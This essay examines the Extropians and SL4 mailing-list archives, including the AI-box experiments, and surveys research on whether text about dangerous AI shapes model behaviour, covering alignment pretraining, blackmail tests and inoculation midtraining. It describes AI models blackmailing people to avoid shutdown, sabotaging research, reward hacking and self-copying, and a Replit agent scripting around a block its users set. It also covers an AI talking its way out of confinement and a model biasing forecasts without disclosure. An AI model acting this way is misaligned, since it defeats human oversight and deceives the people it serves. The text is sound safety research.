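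In May 2003, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard posted his *SIAI critique* to SL4, where it led to a long argument. He complained that Yudkowsky's institute had ignored the role of the political process in making AI safe. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, and believed that most SL4 members did not.

### The AI-box exchanges

Some members thought developers could keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware and talk to it through a text terminal until they trusted it. Yudkowsky believed it would persuade them to let it out. *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) describes how he tried to show this. He played the AI in a private chat, and another person played a gatekeeper who was free to keep refusing. They talked for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky offered to pay $10 if he failed. He ran the experiment twice, with Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both gatekeepers let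 him out.

Not all readers were impressed. Michael Wiik called the exercise ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper alone decided whether the AI had won, and that the point was to refute people who could not imagine being persuaded. Colin Hales argued that understanding comes from experience of the world, so an AI that knew its gatekeeper well enough to win the argument would never have been in the box. Finney wanted outsiders to question the gatekeeper in public first, so everyone could see how determined that person was to refuse.

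Finney's criticism is the strongest. Two volunteers changed their minds for reasons that nobody else could examine. The exchanges provide some evidence that people overestimate their resistance to persuasion, but very little evidence about how an AI would behave.

Training on these threads would expose a model to optimism, pessimism and the view that the whole subject was premature, often within one message, because members quoted what they were rejecting. Yudkowsky wrote a great deal and ran SL4, so his views may be overrepresented. He evidently did not feel that he had won the argument, since in July 2001 he asked members who wrote about war between humans and AIs to at least mention Friendly AI, even if only to call it unworkable.

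### How many tokens

The archive tool began with about 130,000 Extropians messages by some 2,000 authors. Its maker later added extropy-chat, bringing the total to 256,000 messages spanning 20 years. SL4's archive has 21,302 messages. The token totals in the table are based on 253 tokens per message, the average for the Usenet corpus described earlier. The table compares them with a research-scale training run of 550 billion tokens and with Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion.

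| Archive | Estimated tokens | Share of 550 billion | Share of 5.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians and extropy-chat | 65 million | 0.012% | 0.0011% |
| SL4 | 5.4 million | 0.001% | 0.00009% |
| SL4, upper limit | 34 million | 0.006% | 0.0006% |

The upper limit comes from a reply to *SL4 in more legible format* (Ngo, 2021), which offered payment for a readable copy of the archive. Someone downloaded every message page and joined them into one 128 MiB file. At four bytes per token, that is 34 million tokens, but the file includes web page code, headers and stray characters as well as all the quotations. SL4 members often wrote at length, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

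Most of this text is not about AI risk. In the summer of 2000, Extropians subscribers also discussed genetically modified rice, gun laws, cholesterol drugs and whether Yudkowsky should change his name. If a tenth of the Extropians messages were about AI, those messages would contain about 6.5 million tokens.

Quotation reduces the amount of original writing further. The whole Webis Gmane corpus has five lines of quotation for every four of new prose. At that ratio, about 31 million of the two lists' 70 million tokens would be new. Yudkowsky's reply to Wiik has a higher share of new writing, with about 185 new words and 50 quoted ones.

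That reply also shows what filtering can do. Under C4's rules, and with its line breaks intact, only three lines survive:

```
> first lie could be agreement to the protocol.
you can get consent, that shows something in itself.
AI-Box experiment is to show that they are wrong.
```

Wiik wrote the first of these and Yudkowsky wrote the other two. Together they contain 26 of the message's roughly 235 words. If every message lost the same share, C4 would get about 8 million tokens from the two lists. FineWeb might reject the whole page, because only 3 of the page's 33 lines (9%) end in the right punctuation and FineWeb's threshold is 12%.

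Duplicate copies raise the figure. One website holds Yudkowsky's answer to Leitl in two archives, one generated in May 2001 and the other from November 2002. In June 2006 he sent a single message to SL4, extropy-chat and two other lists, each of which could have archived it. Crawlers' access to the older Extropians posts may even have depended on a mirror. According to a comment on Muehlhauser's history, the site that held them used robots.txt to block search engines until Wei Dai, a member of the list, put a copy on GitHub in 2012. But even ten copies of everything would make up only about 0.13% of the 550-billion-token run.

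### Ideas that left the archives

A model can learn these arguments without the archives, and some of them are older than the lists. Muehlhauser traces the fear that machines will replace humanity to Samuel Butler in 1863. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and argued in 1970 that people might be unable to switch off a machine that could outwit them. Vinge claimed in a 1993 essay, nine years before the AI-box exchanges, that physical confinement would not hold a superintelligence.

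List members also restated their arguments elsewhere. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI progress on the Extropians list in 1998 and again in 2008, in blog posts that later became a free book. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposals as an example of technical failure in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Hibbard answered a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), before the book came out. Much of the conversation then moved to LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky helped to found. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the founder of a related mailing list told its members that he now did most of his online discussion on LessWrong. A former SL4 subscriber estimated that by 2011 LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4.

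The paperclip maximizer, probably the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, shows how hard it is to trace ideas back to these lists. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky mentioned in passing, on the Extropians list, a mind devoted to making an endless supply of paperclips. Nobody has found an earlier public reference, though he believes he wrote one. Bostrom used the same example in a paper he presented in Germany that summer and put online in early August. Because authors submit conference papers months ahead, Bostrom may have written his version first. Either could have borrowed from the other, or they could have thought of it separately.

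Bostrom's version spread. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* once credited him with the first description. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* quotes him on an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted the argument in a 2016 blog post to dispute it. Bostrom returned to the wider subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the *Superintelligence FAQ* on LessWrong loosely adapts. By October 2016, someone had copied text from the FAQ word for word onto a personal blog as *What is superintelligence?*

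The thought experiment's meaning changed as it spread. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the AI a badly chosen goal. A later LessWrong entry, *paperclip maximizer*, credits the Extropians list and reports that Yudkowsky had instead meant an AI whose own internal processes settle on a goal that looks arbitrary to people. A chatbot that explains the thought experiment as a story about careless instructions is therefore giving the version that became popular outside the list.

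Some former members credit the Extropians with much more influence. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), whose author reports having administered the list in 1996, treats Bitcoin, prediction markets and the modern pursuit of general AI as products of assumptions that Extropians shared. Some influence is very likely, given the overlap of people. But Muehlhauser's timeline shows the ideas about AI developing over decades, in the work of many people who never belonged to a mailing list.

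Any influence the lists had on those later books and posts would not make the archives important as training data, because a developer who deleted every Extropians and SL4 message would still have the FAQ, its copies, the journalism and the forum posts. The archives contain little text, so their direct effect is probably small. Researchers who wanted to detect it would do better to test for arguments that never spread, such as Goertzel's worry about the 99th generation or Hales's objection to the box, than for paperclips. They would first need to check that nobody had repeated those arguments elsewhere in the training data.

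## Whether text about dangerous AI changes what models believe and do

The Extropians and SL4 archives are a small part of the writing about dangerous AI, and researchers have begun to test how such writing affects models. Their work bears on two separate claims: that training on such text makes a model believe AI is dangerous, and that it makes the model act dangerously.

Text about dangerous AI could change what a model believes about AI, how it behaves, or both. If a hospital asks a model whether an AI system should be free to change its backup settings, a model that believes AI is dangerous might recommend that a person approve every change. If the hospital then puts the same model in charge of the backups and tells it that a newer model will replace it on Friday, the model would be acting dangerously if it secretly copied itself to another server. A model could do either of these things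 without the other, and one that had learned to heed SL4's warnings might be more careful in both roles. Most experiments test whether such text changes behaviour. Evidence on belief comes mainly from asking models for their views after training.

### Stated views on AI risk

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Asked to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers.

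Yudkowsky and his critics argued on SL4 about loss of control, but a model could have learned about it from many other sources. The prompt also described each of the four causes, and its description of loss of control included deception and power-seeking. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. That would explain why the models' answers agree with one another much more than people's do.

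It would not obviously explain why more expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those costing $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, but their training data may also differ. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, though it raised the upper end of their plausible range.

Kauk used one English prompt and warns that "model outputs are not beliefs". A belief should stay the same when the question is reworded, and it should affect the model's advice. There is some evidence on both points. In *LLM alignment experiment*, a LessWrong user asked GPT-4o how likely researchers were to solve AI alignment before 2040. Telling the model to reassure its reader raised the estimate by nearly 30%, while changing the reader from a researcher to a policymaker made little difference.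 The test used an old model and only eight conversations for each wording.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that a company's name can also affect a model's forecast. In their test, a user mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, and mostly did not tell the user that this had influenced its answer. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer. The question was about markets, so the result doesn't show that estimates of extinction risk would shift in the same way, but it is a reason to vary the setting before treating any single percentage as a model's view.

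*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) asked ten configurations of leading models which jobs were morally best, and seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second. Many of the answers resembled those of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The author got similar results with slightly different wordings. But when a commenter, writing as a parent just back from hospital, asked Gemini how to help other families, the answer was nothing like effective altruism.

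The same commenter suggested that most online writing about how to do good in general, rather than for a particular cause, may come from people close to effective altruism. A model asked how to do good could then be giving the most common answer to a question few other people write about. Much the same could be true of AI risk, if most people who publish a probability of extinction take the possibility seriously.

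Models can also be very positive about AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for open-ended advice about investments, degrees, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of the lists of recommendations and usually came first when it did. In a separate test, changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. Anyone who claims that models have learned to fear AI from pessimistic text also has to account for this enthusiasm, although believing that AI pays well is compatible with believing that it might end in disaster.

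These studies did not vary the training data, so they cannot show where the models' views came from. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The claim about behaviour is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set it out in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that a powerful model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if its training data includes blog posts predicting that such models will have them. He suggested that a model learns from its training data how AIs behave, its developers then tell it that it is an AI, and it behaves accordingly.

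Some commenters replied that a sufficiently capable AI would discover deception for itself, whatever its developers left out. Turner answered that he was worried that text saying AIs deceive people would make a model more inclined to deceive, not that it would teach the model that deception is possible. Another commenter pointed to the influence-function results from Grosse and colleagues, in which a story about a man dying in a desert ranked just below the scene with Hal. If a model can learn about self-preservation from stories about people, removing the stories about computers would not stop it from learning the idea.

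Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, feared that people would use the hypothesis to silence anyone who warned about AI. Turner at first resisted adding a disclaimer, then wrote one saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and that their silence would make no difference among trillions of other tokens. He wanted developers to change how they train models. On that view, a mailing list has no reason to avoid the subject. Turner also told a journalist that the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

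### Pretraining with and without text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, was the first controlled test of the hypothesis in pretraining. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

The first model was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI in general and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as Hal. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced it by repeating other documents. The third and fourth models were trained on unfiltered data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, roughly 1% of the total. The AIs in the third model's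 synthetic documents chose misaligned actions, while those in the fourth's faced similar situations and behaved well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One situation drew on AI 2027, a scenario published by Kokotajlo's group. In it, the model has to design its successor and can either make the new system follow its developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

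Another model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and interviews, and the synthetic documents depicted situations like the ones in these questions. The same model wrote the other 1,503 questions from textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues generated no synthetic documents for this second set, so it tests whether the effect extends to new situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

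| Training data | Questions from articles | Held-out questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment stories added | 9% | 6% |

The results support the hypothesis unevenly. Filtering reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, and adding stories about well-behaved AIs reduced them much more. Adding stories about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on situations like those in the stories but had no effect on the held-out questions. Each question had two options, and the researchers tried both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. A rate of 51% therefore doesn't show that a model prefers to misbehave.

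The filter was also too broad to show which text mattered, because it removed ordinary discussion of AI along with warnings and text about killer robots. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had probably not learned the considerations that might make deception attractive. Such gaps can also be harmful. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its developers score a task instead of doing the task properly. A model trained without text about reward hacking might do it less often at first. But if it discovered how to do it by chance during later training, it would have less of the context needed to recognise the behaviour as wrong and correct itself.

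All four models then received the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the questions from articles, compared with 9% for the model trained on alignment stories.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misalignment stories made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did, with or without the added instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, and Li and colleagues explain their 4chan result the same way. Timing seems to matter, however, because when Tice and colleagues added misalignment stories only towards the end of the base model's training, some of the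 increase in misaligned choices lasted through post-training.

Adding text late also used tokens more efficiently. A model trained after midtraining on about 500 million tokens of alignment stories, along with an equal amount of earlier data, had a rate of 15.2% after post-training. Spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of stories throughout training resulted in a rate of 13.2%.

The effects of post-training may also fade. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that after further fine-tuning on harmless data, the models drifted back towards their rates at the end of midtraining.

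The experiment has the controls that studies of finished models lack, but the researchers could afford only one run of each mixture, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than working for hours with access to a company's email. The researchers have published the models, so someone could test the claim about belief by asking the filtered and unfiltered versions Kauk's question, then asking both for advice about the hospital's backups.

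### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these stories under conditions closer to those of a commercial model. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misalignment documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

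On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on alignment stories best and the one trained on misalignment stories worst. The gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The differences between the model trained on alignment stories and the one trained on misalignment stories mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The two differed clearly on only two of seven sets of chat tests. The alignment stories helped more on the set that measures whether a model threatens to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, while the misalignment stories helped more on the set that measures concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without stories. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may have helped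 by making the subject more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

The models' average results did not differ significantly on agentic tasks where they could secretly break rules or cheat at impossible coding problems. On the chat tests, reinforcement learning changed the models' behaviour more than the stories did.

OpenAI's result seriously weakens any inference from Tice and colleagues' percentages to the behaviour of a commercial model. It does less damage to the hypothesis itself. The company acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the effects of text seen earlier in training might last longer. Its researchers also tested only one kind of document, fictional scenarios with a good or bad choice.

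### Blackmail and the assistant's name

In tests using fictional scenarios, published in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In one test, a model working with a company's email learned that the man about to wipe it was having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

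They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools to work on its own. They suggest that in the email test, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

In a similar test, which gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Its safety training was evidently tied to the name, so changing the name weakened the training's effect. This is some evidence that the persona affects behaviour, but it does not show which documents formed the other personas.

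Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. After chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than a comparison model that had the same chat training but had not trained on the stories.

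In a separate experiment, a larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 14 million tokens alone did not cause this drop. The researchers trained versions of a smaller Claude model with and without the constitution documents, then gave them reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

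The effects of OpenAI's documents faded and those of Anthropic's persisted, but the two companies used different methods. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described a particular character, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, and its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The effects of text a model sees before post-training may last longer when post-training encourages the same behaviour.

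Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. This is an inference, because they did not trace the blackmail to any documents or train a model without them. The success of positive stories in training doesn't prove that negative stories caused the blackmail. In a sample reproduced in *Teaching Claude Why*, a model generated reasoning that its goal is to serve American interests and that being shut down would prevent this. Ordinary planning could lead from there to blackmail. The researchers are also unsure why the positive stories worked. Many described only ordinary difficult conversations, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

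### Whether post-training matters more

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes the main case against the hypothesis. Critics had told the group that publishing AI 2027, a scenario in which AIs deceive their developers, might help bring about what it described. The group replied that pretraining influences a model's values much less than post-training does, whether the post-training is for good conduct or for success at tasks.

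Its first argument is that current models behave much as their developers train them to. Claude does not act like the Terminator, and it shares its developer's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet care less about. Unwanted traits such as flattery also seem to come more from what post-training rewarded than from old text.

The second argument is that models could learn dangerous behaviour from how they are trained on tasks, without reading any stories about dangerous AI. Developers increasingly train models on difficult tasks with checkable answers, which could teach the models to pursue success at the expense of everything else. A coding agent on the Replit platform, described by AI Futures Project, showed the kind of persistence that such training could teach. It edited a file after its users had told it not to. When they blocked its access,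 it wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to talk them into making the change.

The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu, in which a model became more likely to reward hack after training on documents that described Claude reward hacking. Simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the effect. The group argues that any one scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that if the hypothesis were true, developers could filter out the bad stories or add a million good ones.

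One reader agreed that such text is a tiny share of training data but thought the essay too dismissive. The reader argued that in situations unlike anything in its post-training, a model falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. As an example, the reader compared chatbots that encourage users' delusions to the scheming flatterers of literature, such as Iago in *Othello*.

Kutasov and colleagues later proposed much the same account of the blackmail, but their results also support AI Futures Project's position. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of chat, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, almost eliminated misbehaviour in their tests. This was the most effective training set they found for its size. The two positions are compatible if post-training determines behaviour in the situations it covers and pretraining affects behaviour in the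 others. Developers can close a gap in post-training once they know about it, so the hypothesis is most worrying for situations that nobody has thought to test.

Two papers from September 2026 examine which training effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) focuses on how midtraining and post-training interact, in response to conflicting results from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can limit what a model later learns from bad examples. Their team includes several of the researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* and one from OpenAI.

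Researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehaved only in a quarantine mode, marked with a newly invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice labelled as belonging to that mode. On broader tests without the label, the model gave misaligned responses 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and labels but had not trained on the documents.

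This suggests that descriptions of bad AI behaviour can be protective if they also explain where that behaviour belongs. But the method did not work reliably for models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the labelled ones could bring the bad behaviour back. Telling a model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked at least as well as this method. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the technique is not ready for developers to rely on.

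### How much carries over to mailing lists

None of these experiments tested mailing list archives separately. They used either synthetic text designed for the purpose or a filter that removed almost everything about AI. Any mailing list messages in the filtering experiment would first have had to pass DCLM's quality classifier.

The lists and the experiments also differ much in the amount of text involved. If all of the SL4 messages and a tenth of the Extropians messages concern AI, the two lists contain roughly 12 million tokens on the subject, by the earlier estimate. The table compares this with the amounts used in the experiments.

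| Text | Tokens | When the model trained on it | Multiple of the lists' 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text that Tice and colleagues filtered out | 46.5 billion | Throughout pretraining | 3,900 |
| Tice and colleagues' stories, full amount | 5.5 billion | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 460 |
| Tice and colleagues' stories, late version | 500 million | During or after midtraining | 42 |
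| OpenAI's stories | 340 million | After pretraining | 28 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' documents | 300 million | After pretraining | 25 |
| Anthropic's stories, small set | 14 million | After pretraining | 1.2 |

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the questions from articles. If every token removed from pretraining had contributed equally, the lists' share would be

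14 × 12 million / 46.5 billion ≈ 0.0036 points

That is about a tenth of one question out of 2,671. Some tokens surely contributed more than others, since an argument about whether an AI would deceive its makers is more relevant than a review of a voice assistant. But even if list text had a hundred times the average influence, the effect would be about a third of a percentage point, far too small to detect from one run of each mixture.

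The model trained on Anthropic's small set of stories in a concentrated block, after pretraining and shortly before it learned to act as an assistant. Archived posts are normally scattered through pretraining, so the stories may not be a real exception, even though the set is hardly larger than the lists.

The synthetic documents also show an AI making a choice and usually give its reasons, whereas list members argue with one another about what some future AI would do. The AI-box exchanges, in which Yudkowsky played an AI that talked its way out of confinement, may be the closest thing on SL4 to a misalignment story. His proposals for Friendly AI are closer to alignment stories, since they describe a machine that wants to correct its programmers' mistakes.

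Nobody knows which would have more effect, or how well a model learns from an idea that one member states and the next rejects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites evidence that models can learn synthetic documents imperfectly when they contain negations, which are very common in list threads.

There is no comparable measure of how the amount of text about dangerous AI affects what models believe, because the studies of their stated views did not change the training data. The lists' strong disagreements about AI are at least not visible in the narrow range of answers that Kauk collected.

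The archives could matter more if a developer used them late in training. Repeating 12 million tokens about 42 times would match the 500 million tokens of stories in Tice and colleagues' late-training experiments, although repeating the same posts is not equivalent to using that many different documents. A developer looking for serious discussion of AI risk to add to midtraining might well consider SL4. It would then be worth testing the model's behaviour with and without the list, because a collection of warnings could make a model either more cautious or more inclined to act like the dangerous AIs it had read about.
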